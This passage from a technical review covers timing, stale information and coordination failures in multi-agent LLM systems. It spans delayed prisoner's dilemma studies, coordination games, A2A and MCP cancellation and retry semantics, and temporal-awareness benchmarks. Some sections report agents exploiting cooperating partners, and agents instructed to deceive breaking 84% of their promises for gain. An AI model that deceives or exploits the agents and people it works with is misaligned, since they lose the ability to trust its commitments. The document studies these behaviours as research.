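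Some companies cite MAST as evidence about stale information. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail on State, Not on Reasoning* (Zhu, 2026) says that 37% of multi-agent failures are "state failures: stale reads, divergent views, and orphaned mutations". Zhu runs TierZero AI, which sells agents designed to keep a consistent view of shared state. Augment Code's *Why Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail and How to Fix Them* also lists state synchronization under the same 37% figure. Yang and colleagues made a similar claim in their position paper.

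None of MAST's 14 failure types concerns delays, stale information or race conditions. The 37% refers to "inter-agent misalignment", which has six types: restarting a conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting away from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning. As with CooperBench, a late message could have caused some of these failures, but MAST has no separate label for such cases, so its percentages don't show what share of failures involved timing.

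The systems behind MAST were also unlikely to have many timing faults. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), their agents shared a single workspace and a single orchestrator, the program that directs the agents. When one program controls the order in which agents act, messages have fewer chances to cross or arrive out of order. This fits Khan's finding of no stale generation in 600 of the traces.

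The 36.94% figure is also out of date. *Maat* (2026) notes that the latest revision of MAST has different percentages. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) traces the figure to an analysis of just over 200 runs, while Zhu attributes it to more than 1,600. Even with a current figure, researchers could not establish how common timing faults are without recording when each message was sent, when it arrived and when the receiver used it, along with any changes to the facts in between.

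## Games and puzzles in which agents see each other's moves late

In the fault-injection studies, the agents on each team shared a goal, so a late message could make the team fail a task but gave no agent a reason to exploit another. Agents that work for different owners may have one. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tests how delay affects two such agents in a prisoner's dilemma.

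In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version studied, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Repeating the game gives the players a reason to cooperate, because each can punish the other in later rounds. The well-known tit-for-tat strategy starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

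### A prisoner's dilemma with a clock

Each trial lasted 60 seconds. Every second, both agents chose a move and sent it to a server, which calculated their rewards from the moves it had on record. A new move took effect only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds, and the other agent learned of it then. The agents knew about the delay, and their instructions told them to maximize their own reward but did not mention exploiting anyone. Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten trials at each delay with GPT-5-mini and ten with Claude Sonnet 4.

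Delay makes defecting more profitable. With a delay of five seconds, the victim sees a defection as soon as it takes effect, but its retaliation takes another five seconds to arrive. Until then, the defector earns 5 points a second instead of 3, a gain of 10 points. With a delay of 20 seconds, the gain is 40.

Mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, as this would suggest, but partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Exploitation, where one agent defects against a cooperator, rose at the shorter delays and partly fell back at the longer ones. Mutual defection hardly changed. The pattern was the same for both models.

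Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall to the weaker threat of retaliation. In a trial with a five-second delay, one agent wrote of its partner, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and then chose to defect. The partner may already have retaliated without the agent seeing it yet, but the agent took the lack of news as evidence about its partner's character. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to slower retaliation, which leaves less room for long chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation.

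### Does cooperation really recover at long delays?

To test this explanation, the researchers built a simple mathematical model with no LLMs. With probability p, a player copies the move it sees its opponent making. Otherwise, it defects with probability a × d, where d is the delay in seconds. For p = 0.8, a = 0.1 and a five-second delay, the chance that a player defects because of the delay is 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 = 10% per move. Simulations of the model largely reproduced the fall and recovery.

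Working through the model by hand suggests that the recovery depends on the short trials. If q is the chance that the opponent is currently defecting, the chance that a player's next move is a defection is

0.8q + 0.2 × (0.1 × delay)

The term in brackets is a probability, so it stops rising when it reaches 1 at ten seconds. Suppose both players start by cooperating. With a 20-second delay, nothing changes for the first 20 seconds. The defection rate is then 20% for the next 20 seconds and 36% for the last 20 seconds of the trial. With a five-second delay, the same process can repeat 11 times.

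| Delay | Delay-driven defection per move | Defection rate in the last 20 of 60 seconds | Defection rate in an endless game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 s | 10% | 44% | 50% |
| 10 s | 20% | 63% | 100% |
| 15 s | 20% | 46% | 100% |
| 20 s | 20% | 36% | 100% |

In an endless game, the model shows no recovery. Longer delays look better in a 60-second trial because defection has less time to spread. The same may be true of the language-model agents, especially since the researchers measured only the last 20 seconds of each trial. Trials lasting, say, ten times the delay would settle the question.

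The agents' memory is another possible cause. Each agent saw only the changes from the past 15 seconds. With a 20-second delay, an agent's own defection had disappeared from its view by the time the retaliation took effect, so the retaliation looked unprovoked. This could have made agents more or less forgiving, but the effect begins at about the delays where cooperation recovered.

The fall at moderate delays is better supported, but it comes from only ten trials per delay and one personality. Every agent had instructions to be highly agreeable, not very conscientious and highly neurotic. The researchers observed that these agents often returned to cooperation soon after defecting, which less agreeable agents might not do. Both agents also always had the same delay. A defector gains more when its victim responds more slowly, so a fast agent should be able to exploit a slow one, but the experiment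 did not test this.

### People cooperate more when they can react quickly

The economists Friedman and Oprea (2012) had already run a similar experiment with people. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, pairs of students played 60-second games for real money. When the students could switch moves at any moment, the median pair cooperated 89% of the time. When the game had only eight rounds of 7.5 seconds, the median was 25%, and with a single round it was zero.

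The students in the continuous game usually responded to a defection in about 0.6 seconds, so defecting gained very little and trusting the other player risked little. The payoffs can be scaled so that mutual cooperation gives each player 10 points and a lone cooperator gets 0. A lone defector then gets x, and mutual defection gives each player y. A player who cooperates until the other defects loses at most (x + y − 10)τ points compared with perfect timing, where τ is the reaction time as a fraction of the game. With x = 18 and y = 4, the maximum loss is 0.12 points for a reaction time of 0.6 seconds (τ = 0.01), but 1.5 points with eight rounds (τ = 1/8).

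From this reasoning and some further assumptions, Friedman and Oprea derived a formula for the median share of time spent in mutual cooperation:

c = 1 − √2 · xτ / (10 − y)

They then tested the formula by varying the number of rounds from 2 to 60. Cooperation fell almost linearly as the reaction time grew, close to the formula's predictions. With two or four rounds, it never began.

With the payoffs from the language-model experiment, the formula gives cooperation rates of 71% at a delay of 5 seconds, 41% at 10, 12% at 15 and zero at 20. The agents' cooperation fits this pattern where it dropped at moderate delays, but not where it recovered. The comparison is loose because the students played in rounds, which limited both how often they could change moves and how soon they saw the other player's moves. The students also played more than 30 games each and could learn from them.

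### How cooperation can survive a delay

Cooperation can survive delay if the players are patient and the game has no fixed end. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proves this by dividing one game into several. Suppose every move becomes visible within two rounds. The players treat rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 5, 8 as another, and rounds 3, 6, 9 as a third. In round 4, they respond only to round 1, which both have seen by then. Each of the three games works as if there were no delay, except that its rounds are further apart.

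Players need more patience to cooperate when punishment comes later. Let δ be the value a player places on a point in the next round compared with a point now. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and permanent retaliation, a defector gains 2 points once and then loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.5. If moves take up to K rounds to become visible, the condition becomes δ^(K+1) ≥ 0.5, which requires a δ of at least 0.89 for a delay of five rounds and 0.97 for 20.

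The proof relies on every observation being labeled with its round number, and messages between agents would need the same label. An agent following this strategy would not assume that a defection had been tolerated just because it had not yet seen retaliation, since it would wait until a response could have arrived before drawing a conclusion. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, however. Constant defection is also stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and nothing guarantees that agents will find the better outcome.

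With more than two players, one who sees every move immediately can limit how much delays between the others hinder cooperation. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2010) gives a three-player example in which two players see each other's moves a round late and the third sees everything immediately. The discount factor δ needed for cooperation rises from 0.33 to 0.41. However long the delay between the other players becomes, the required δ never exceeds 0.5, as long as at least one player sees each defection immediately and stops cooperating. In a system of agents with different owners, a single well-connected monitor might cost less than fast links between everyone.

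### Falling out of step

Two agents can get stuck in a cycle of retaliation even when each sees the other's last move before choosing again. Suppose both play tit-for-tat and one defects once. In the next round its partner retaliates, but by then the first agent has returned to cooperation. They then swap roles every round, because each copies the other's previous move just as the other changes it.

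*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) describes a 30-round game like this between two Gemma-3-12B agents. The software randomly reversed 10% of the moves, so an agent could never be sure that a defection was deliberate. One agent defected in round 6 to see how its partner would respond. After that, one agent tended to retaliate just as the other returned to cooperation. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

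A message about an agent's next move gives its partner more current information than the agent's last move does. In one game with messages, two agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. Across the experiment, messages raised the chance that an agent with no special personality would return to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

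This works only if the message is honest. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that in a four-player game with a shared resource, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 points a round with messages and 3.76 without.

### When everyone moves at once

In all these games, delay matters because it changes what a selfish agent can gain by defecting. Agents that want the same outcome have no reason to defect, but they can still fail if they choose at the same moment, because none can take the others' choices into account. A faster network wouldn't help, since those choices haven't been made yet.

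In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave networks of 4 to 16 agents several tasks of this kind. Each agent could write only to its neighbors. All agents wrote at the same time, and their messages arrived in the next round. In the coloring task, the agents had to sort themselves into a limited number of groups so that no two neighbors shared a group. There was always a free group for every agent, but they had only four to six rounds of messages to agree on their groups.

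In one run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent named Samuel saw that many neighbors had chosen group 2, so it proposed group 3. In the next round, it found that five neighbors had also proposed group 3. Samuel wrote to one of them, Tyler, "Message lag is confusing." Tyler replied, "Messages definitely crossed," and explained that it had already moved away from group 2. Both agents understood the problem, but they couldn't tell from this which of them should move next.

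Another run failed because of stale information. The agents had to form pairs, and in round 2 Kyle and Dorothy each told the other that they were trying to pair with someone else. Neither of those pairings formed, so the two were still free to pair with each other, but each relied on the old message and never asked again. Checking before the final answer would probably have prevented the failure.

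The results depended on whether the agents had to agree or differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 99% of the tasks in which all agents had to choose the same number, but only 62% of the coloring tasks. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 99% and 5%. Electing a single leader also requires agents to give different answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 89% of those tasks and GPT-4.1 mini 86%. Every agent had a unique name, so the agents could settle an election with a simple rule such as "first in the alphabet", whereas coloring takes many separate decisions.

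Some agents tried to agree on an order for choosing. In a coloring task, an agent using o4-mini sent its neighbors the number 42 as its priority and asked for theirs. Most replied with a number, but not all of them followed the resulting order, and three ended up in a different group from the one they had announced.

### Why the philosophers starve

In the dining philosophers puzzle, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari used in *DPBench*, agents that all make the same choice can end up with the worst result, a deadlock. Each of the five agents needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, each waits for the fork its neighbor holds, and none can eat until one of them gives up a fork. The repair and release agents deadlocked over their locks in the same way.

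The table gives the share of games that Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted as deadlocks when agents could not exchange messages. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 games.

| Agents | All move at once | One moves at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

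Taking turns solved the problem for most of the models because each agent could see which forks its neighbors had already taken. Claude and Grok were exceptions, but their failures had a different cause. Claude's agents chose to wait in about 36% of their moves, compared with 11% for Gemini's, and many games ran out of time in a standoff. The study counts these standoffs as deadlocks, although the agents weren't strictly waiting on each other in a circle. Even so, Claude's groups ate slightly more per step than Gemini's, though the difference was within the margin of error.

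Random agents do well because they rarely all choose alike. If each of five agents flips a coin to decide which fork to take first, the chance that all five choose the same side is 2/2⁵, or about 6%. With ten agents it is 2/2¹⁰, or 0.2%. This helps explain why larger tables had fewer deadlocks. The drop in deadlocks also shows that Gemini's agents did not behave identically, since identical agents would deadlock at a table of any size.

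A single round of messages hardly helped, probably because the agents wrote simultaneously, without knowing each other's plans. Three rounds let them read those plans and change their own. That was enough for Gemini's agents, although they did what they had announced only 76% of the time. Giving agents a record of the last three or five steps had no clear effect. Agents need to know what their neighbors are about to do, and the record covers only past steps.

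### Breaking the tie

A rule that gives agents different roles takes less computation than negotiation. Three rounds of messages took four to five times as many model calls, whereas the rule about odd and even seats only added a paragraph to the instructions. With that rule, the group ate 0.73 meals per step, compared with 0.56 after three rounds of messages. Telling agents to wait a turn or two now and then also prevented deadlocks, but the group ate only 0.28 meals per step.

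Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show why identical agents can't rely on chance. Suppose two agents must collect eight objects, and neither gets anything if both reach for the same one. If they choose independently with the same probabilities, they collide at least one time in eight, whatever those probabilities are. The best possible chance of collecting everything in four steps without a collision is

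7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 27%

Randomness also hurts when both agents have to choose the same object, because it makes their choices diverge. The experiments tested both kinds of task with two copies of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The copies had ten steps and could not exchange messages.

| Instructions | Each object needs one agent | Each object needs both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% |
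| Predict the partner, then respond | 73% | 87% |
| Work out a division from the task and your role | 99% | 100% |

Predicting the partner's choice can fail when the partner is a copy of the agent, because if each expects the other to take the red ball, both reach for the blue one. The predictions were over 90% accurate when both agents had to choose the same object, but only about 30% when they had to choose different ones.

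The best method used labels such as "leader" and "follower", but the agents also had to work out what the labels implied, for example that the leader starts at the top of the list and the follower at the bottom. With randomness switched off, pairs that had only the labels never finished a task in which they had to divide the objects. Since both copies reason in much the same way, they usually arrive at the same division. They might not if they have different information about the scene, so this method also depends on reasonably current information.

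Prediction worked better in the dining puzzle, where asking Gemini's agents to think about their neighbors' moves cut deadlocks from 90% to 5%. The instructions also suggested waiting if everybody was likely to reach for a fork. Avoiding a deadlock only requires that the agents don't all do the same thing, while collecting all the objects requires them to divide the work correctly, repeatedly.

Whether agents coordinate depends on both the rules of interaction and the ability of the model. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's tests with Gemini show how much the rules matter, but their conclusion that the rules decide the outcome, rather than the model's ability, goes too far. *LoopBench* (2025) gave agents a coloring puzzle on rings of 3, 5 and 11. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 55% and 72% for how close the agents came to a solution, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano scored close to zero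 under the same rules.

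## What agent protocols promise about delivery, cancellation and asking for help

Agents in these games did better when a rule set when each agent moved. Agents from different companies need common rules for more basic tasks, such as handing over a job, reporting on it and stopping it. Two open protocols, Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), provide such rules. A2A lets one agent give work to another without access to the other's memory or tools. MCP connects an agent to tools and data. In both, a client sends requests and a server answers them.

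Version 1.0 of A2A is the protocol's first stable specification, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still listed version 1.0.0 in November. The July 28, 2026 version of MCP replaced the November 25, 2025 version. MCP's rules for long jobs are in an extension called Tasks, whose June 2026 draft may differ in detail from the final text.

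Both specifications use MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options. A client can't count on anything marked SHOULD or MAY unless the server's developer confirms it.

### What a client can rely on

The table draws on the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* and three MCP documents: *Cancellation* (2026), *Tasks*, and *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers web connections.

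| Feature | Required | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| A2A messages | The sender gives each message a unique ID | The receiver may use the ID to detect duplicates |
| A2A live updates | Updates arrive in order; a new subscription starts with the task's current state | The server may store status messages for later |
| A2A push notices | The server tries at least once; the client confirms receipt | The server may retry, and may give up after repeated failures |
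| MCP web requests | The server treats a closed connection as a cancellation | The server should then stop the work |
| MCP timeouts | Nothing | The client should set a timeout for every request |
| MCP tasks | The server saves a task before returning its ID | The server decides whether to create a task at all |

If a supervisor following an A2A task loses its connection for a minute, it can subscribe again. It first receives the task's current state, so it learns of any change it missed, but it may never receive the status messages from that minute. The specification warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information and recommends returning results as artifacts, which are outputs stored with the task. A payment agent that notices a suspicious invoice number should therefore report it in an artifact rather than a status message.

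Push notices go to a web address the client registers. A promise to try delivery at least once is weaker than a promise to deliver at least once, because a single failed attempt satisfies the first. Retries can produce duplicates, and a retried notice could arrive after a newer one. The client can avoid most of these problems by treating each notice as a prompt to fetch the task's current state.

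Updates can also arrive late because a proxy, a machine that relays web traffic, collects them before passing them on. MCP recommends a header that switches this off.

MCP has a limited freshness check. According to its list of revisions, *Key Changes* (2026), a server must now state how many milliseconds certain results are likely to stay current, including files and other data that a client reads. A price list marked 60,000 is probably good for a minute. The number is only a hint, since a price could change after ten seconds. The client can also subscribe to change notices, but a purchasing tool that must never use an old price needs its own version check.

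A task can also have a lifetime, counted from its creation, after which the server may mark it as failed and delete it. One example in the draft has a lifetime of 60 seconds and a suggested interval of five seconds between status requests. An agent that reasoned for three minutes between requests might find the task marked as failed or deleted. In either case, it could not conclude that the work had not been done.

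### Received, accepted, understood, carried out

A reply such as "OK" can mean that the server has received the message, accepted it as a task, understood what the client wants, or done the work.

| Meaning | In A2A | In MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Received | No separate reply to a request; the new task implies it | An empty reply, for example to a task cancellation |
| Accepted as a task | A task ID and the state "submitted" or "working" | A task ID, if the server creates a task |
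| Understood | No state for this | No state for this |
| Carried out | The state "completed", usually with an artifact | A final result without a tool error |

In A2A, an agent may reject a task at the start or later, once it finds that it can't or won't continue, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which lists the protocol's definitions.

Neither protocol has a standard way to confirm that an agent has understood a request. The closest substitute is for the agent to restate the job before it starts, for example "pay invoice 117, 800 euros, today", and wait for the client to approve. Developers can build this with the states that request input, but neither protocol requires it. This matters because many of the pairs that failed in CooperBench had received a clear account of their partner's work and then ignored it.

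MCP's replies are easy to misread. If a bank declines a payment, the task can still end as "completed", because "failed" covers only errors in handling the request itself. The client has to look inside the result for the tool's error. Replies also have a separate `resultType` field. When a client asks about a payment that is still running, the reply has the `resultType` "complete" and the status "working". Here "complete" describes only the reply, so software that reads `resultType` instead of the status would treat the payment as finished.

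In A2A, "completed" means that the task finished successfully, but the agent itself reports this status. Under the end-to-end argument of Saltzer and colleagues, the supervisor would need to check the bank's record to be sure that the money had moved.

### A stop that arrives during a payment

Suppose a supervisor has told a payment agent to send 800 euros to a bicycle supplier. The supplier then withdraws its offer, and the supervisor sends a message to stop the payment. What the supervisor learns depends on the protocol and on how far the payment has gone.

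| When the stop arrives | A2A | Ordinary MCP request | MCP task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent contacts the bank | Normally the state "canceled" | No reply | Empty reply; the status normally becomes "cancelled" |
| After the agent instructs the bank, before the bank answers | The current state, perhaps still "working" | No reply | Empty reply; the status may stay "working" |
| After the bank has paid and the task has ended | An error: too late to cancel | No reply | Empty reply; the status is "completed" |
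| Never, because the stop is lost | No reply | No reply | No reply |

In the first case, an A2A supervisor and the payment agent can both rule out the payment going through. In the second, even the payment agent can't, because the bank may already be moving the money. The agent can try to recall the payment, but should leave the task open until the bank answers.

The third case is dangerous with an ordinary Model Context Protocol (MCP) request. The payment agent has already paid, but the supervisor may treat the payment as stopped. MCP guidance says the client should ignore any response that arrives after it cancels. Over a web connection, the client cancels by closing the connection, and the server must then send nothing more, so no late response can arrive. This is sensible for a search that is no longer needed, but for a payment, the ignored or unsent response would have corrected the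 supervisor's mistake.

With an MCP task, the supervisor can keep checking the status until the task ends. The draft doesn't require these checks, and it allows the client to delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. Under the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), the reply to a task cancellation contained the task's final state. A third protocol is more informative about ordinary requests. Agent Client Protocol's *Request Cancellation stabilized* (2026) allows a cancelled request to return either a partial result or an explicit "Request Cancelled" error.

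Unlike the early kill order in MapReduce, an A2A cancellation can't arrive before the request it is meant to stop, because the client needs the task's ID to cancel it and only the server can create that ID. But by default, the client gets no reply until the task ends or needs input, so it may receive the ID too late to stop anything. Another passage in the specification, however, requires the call to return immediately. Developers can get the ID early by explicitly setting the option for an immediate reply or by using live updates, which begin with the task and its ID.

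MCP requires both sides to handle late cancellations gracefully, but software doesn't always do so. A bug report titled *AssertionError* describes a crash in version 1.27.0 of MCP's Python toolkit. If a cancellation arrived after the server had finished the work but before it had sent the response, the server marked the request as answered, then crashed when it tried to answer it. That version included a fix for a related crash, but not for this one.

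### Why a sent stop is not a confirmed stop

When the supervisor sends a stop request, it can't tell whether the server received it until an empty acknowledgment arrives. Under the Model Context Protocol draft, the server must acknowledge a task cancellation but need not stop the work. Only the state "canceled" indicates that the agent ended the task early. Even then, money may have moved, because the agent could have instructed the bank before cancelling its own task.

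Suppose the supervisor orders the same bicycle from a second supplier immediately after sending the stop request. If the first payment has already gone through, the shop has spent 1,600 euros instead of 800. It would be safer for the supervisor to wait for the first task to end and check the bank's record before ordering again. Any agent whose correction arrives after work has begun has the same difficulty, but here the receiver may be unable to undo the work.

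If the reply to a cancel request is lost, an A2A client can send the request again, because repeated cancellations have the same effect as one. But the reply to the second request may be "task not found", which could mean either that the server cancelled the task and then deleted it, or that the task, such as a payment, finished and the server then deleted its record.

### A payment request with no reply

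Now suppose nobody wants to stop the payment, but the supervisor has received no reply 60 seconds after the request. The request may have been lost, the payment agent may still be working, or it may have paid and its reply may have been lost. The supervisor can't tell which, as in the two generals problem.

An agent that resends the payment can pay the supplier twice. Suppose a duplicate payment costs 50 euros to reverse and a missed payment costs 10 euros in late fees. If p is the probability that the first payment went through, resending has an expected cost of 50p and doing nothing has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). Resending is cheaper only if p is below 1/6.

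An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender repeats with every attempt. It removes most of this risk because the receiver can return the first result instead of paying again. In A2A, the message ID can serve as the key if the client reuses it. However, the specification allows agents to check for duplicates but does not require it, so a client needs to know that a particular agent checks before relying on the key.

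In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the request ID can't serve as the key for recognizing duplicates, because a client that loses its connection must resend the request with a new ID. Suppose the network drops for a second just after the bank has paid. The server must treat the lost connection as a cancellation, so it can't return the result. When the client resends the request, the server can't recognize it as a duplicate without another key. The tool needs a separate field for that key, such as `payment_key: "invoice-117"`, and the payment service behind it must honor the key too.

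The November 2025 version let a client reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. In March 2025, the contributor jspahrsummers (2025) had proposed a change titled "Disconnection shouldn't be cancellation". The new rule is simpler for servers because they no longer have to keep missed messages, but tool builders must do more to make retries safe.

The agent's software should create the key, because a language model might invent a new one for the second attempt. The receiver should reject a repeated key if the amount or recipient has changed. The client still needs to check that its information is current before it resends, in case the supplier has cancelled the invoice.

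Asking for the task's status is safer than resending, but it requires the task's ID, which may have been in the lost reply. An A2A client can list its recent tasks and filter them by conversation or time. If the payment isn't listed, the request may still be on its way. MCP's Tasks extension has no way to list tasks, partly because a badly built list could reveal one client's tasks to another. An MCP client without the ID would need a tool that looks up payments by invoice number.

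Waiting makes sense when there is some sign that the work continues. MCP allows a client to restart its timeout whenever it receives a progress notice, and recommends an overall limit so that a faulty server can't keep the client waiting forever. A client with a 60-second timeout that receives a notice every 20 seconds could keep waiting until it reaches an overall limit of, say, ten minutes. But the notices show only that the server is active, and waiting can't recover a lost reply.

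For the 800-euro payment, the supervisor should ask for the status if it has the ID. If it doesn't have the ID but knows the receiver honors the key, it should resend. Resending worked well in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but those measured recovery from lost messages, and a duplicate payment does more harm than a repeated message. If neither option is available, the supervisor should look up the payment at the bank or escalate to someone who can.

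### How an agent can ask for help

An A2A agent that can't continue can set its task's status to "input required", or to "authentication required" if it lacks permission. The task then pauses until the client sends another message with the same task ID. The definition of "input required" refers to "user input", and A2A uses "user" for anyone on the client's side, including another agent, so the question may go to an agent that knows no more than the one asking.

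MCP separates questions for a person from requests to the client's model. For an ordinary request, the server returns "input required" with its questions, and the client repeats the request with the answers. For a task, the questions appear in the task's status. The client may see a question again just after answering it, because the server can acknowledge the answer before it updates the status. Each question has its own key, so the client can avoid asking the person twice.

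A task can also expire while it waits for a person to answer. In a longer example in the Tasks draft, a task has a lifetime of one hour from its creation. If the agent asks a question at 5 PM and the manager answers at 9 AM the next day, the server may already have deleted the task, unless it extended the lifetime.

These states work only if the agent with the problem can still communicate. A payment agent that has crashed can't ask for input, so the agent waiting for it has to escalate. Suppose a purchasing agent working for the supervisor sends a payment request and gets no reply. It can change its own task to "input required" and report: "I requested 800 euros for invoice 117 at 10:00. I had received no reply by 10:05. The payment may have gone through." The supervisor can then check before paying again. Neither protocol has a state for conflicting information, so an agent that gets two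 different account numbers for the same supplier would have to explain the conflict in the text of its question.

The experiments described so far give little evidence on whether agents would ask for help. The CooperBench agent whose question went unanswered and the prisoner's dilemma agent that mistook a delay for patience both guessed when information was missing, but neither had a supervisor to ask. Zhou and colleagues gave no credit for asking in their scoring.

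An "input required" state also helps only if the agent recognizes that there is something to ask about. The repair agent that dismissed the canary did not. When a reply is missing, software can decide to ask for input without relying on the model, by pausing the task whenever a payment request times out and its outcome is unknown.

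## Testing and training agents to notice that time has passed

Software can use a timeout to detect a missing reply, but a reading can go out of date without triggering one. Unless the software forces a freshness check, the agent has to decide whether to look again. Many of the models tested in 2025 and 2026 made this decision badly, though not all for the same reason.

### A gap before the last question

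*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a dataset built from 1,864 conversations on 76 topics. In each one, the agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that the old result might answer. Every conversation has three versions, which differ only in how much time passes before that last question. The table gives the average gaps.

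| How fast the facts change | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | An airline's baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | Free hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly agreed and dropped the other 46%. A model's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. Guessing and always calling the tool both score 50%.

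The test covered eighteen models. Without timestamps, nothing in the conversation showed how long the gap was, and the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, even though the researchers had removed the doubtful cases. Stating the gap outright ("2 minutes passed") didn't improve most models' scores and raised the rest by at most four points.

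Timestamps mostly made the models call tools more often, including when people thought a call was pointless. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar, so they may be roughly estimating elapsed time from the number of messages. That would work badly in a pipeline, where fifty messages can take a minute or a single message can take an hour.

One apparent cause is that the Qwen3 models usually didn't consider the gap. Timestamps appeared in fewer than 4% of their written reasoning texts, and words such as "time" or "hour" in at most 16%. A general reminder that the environment may change had little effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models.

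Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. They required a wider margin between the two responses when the judges had agreed more strongly. They trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the topics, tested them on the other 26, and reported "massive alignment gains" for all five, so the models had learned something that applied to new topics. But GPT-4o had written all the conversations to the same few patterns, with time gaps from the same ranges, so the result doesn't show that the skill would carry over to a real pipeline. The study also used human opinion about when to look as its standard, and nobody checked whether the facts had changed.

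### Knowing the date and ignoring it

A newer test, described in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes knowing the time from using it. In its scenarios, a user books an appointment, such as a health check on May 6, and the agent keeps notes on how to prepare. On June 5 the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. Nobody has recorded whether the appointment took place, so a good answer doesn't prepare the user for it or assume that they went.

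The four models, out of five, that showed their reasoning looked up the date in 94% of cases where the request omitted it. After the appointment date had passed, 42 of 92 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming, although the agent had just checked the clock. In 342 of a larger set of 346 answers, the model noted in its reasoning that the date had passed, but 116 of those answers still treated the appointment as upcoming.

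Su and colleagues tried three ways of supplying the missing information. Each row compares matching cases.

| Information supplied | Errors with only a clock tool | Errors with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the request | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| A clock reading inserted before the answer | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| A statement that the appointment date has passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

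The last row may explain why stating the gap had so little effect in TicToc. A model told "2 minutes passed" still has to work out whether the old result is good, whereas "the date has passed" gives it the answer. Software can supply that answer whenever it depends on a date or a version number. It is odd, though, that the statement worked so well when the models' own reasoning nearly always contained the same fact. Su and colleagues suggest that models under pressure to be helpful fall back on the concrete checklist in their notes, but the experiment did not test this.

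As a side effect of the statement, the agent used wording associated with a completed appointment in 54% of the answers that followed. Some of that wording was hedged, but in other cases the agent had probably replaced an outdated assumption with an unfounded one.

The models differed widely. After checking the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the original error in 20 of 24 answers, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21. Evidently, not all language models have this weakness. All the conversations were synthetic, in Chinese, and ended with the same question, so the error rates would probably differ in other kinds of conversation.

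Some memories have no expiry date and become outdated because of a remark about something else. Suppose an agent remembers that a customer collects orders from the Berlin shop, and the customer later mentions a new home in Madrid. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice such indirect changes. *PACMI* (2026) points out that searching the memory by relevance doesn't help, because the old note is still highly relevant to a question about collecting an order. It proposes linking each memory to the ones it depends on, so that a new address also casts doubt on the collection point, and keeping the old note as history. Its benchmark supplied the links between the older memories, but a working agent would have to create them itself, and a missing link would leave the old note in use.

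### A clock that runs while the agent thinks

In these tests, the world changes only between the user's messages. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which it also changes while the agent is working. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and taxis. Each of its 800 basic scenarios contains a graph of events. Some events occur at a fixed time and others at a set interval after another event, so a friend's reply can arrive a minute after the agent writes to her. The software collects notifications and adds them to the agent's context before each call to the model, so the agent can learn of a change between steps but not during one.

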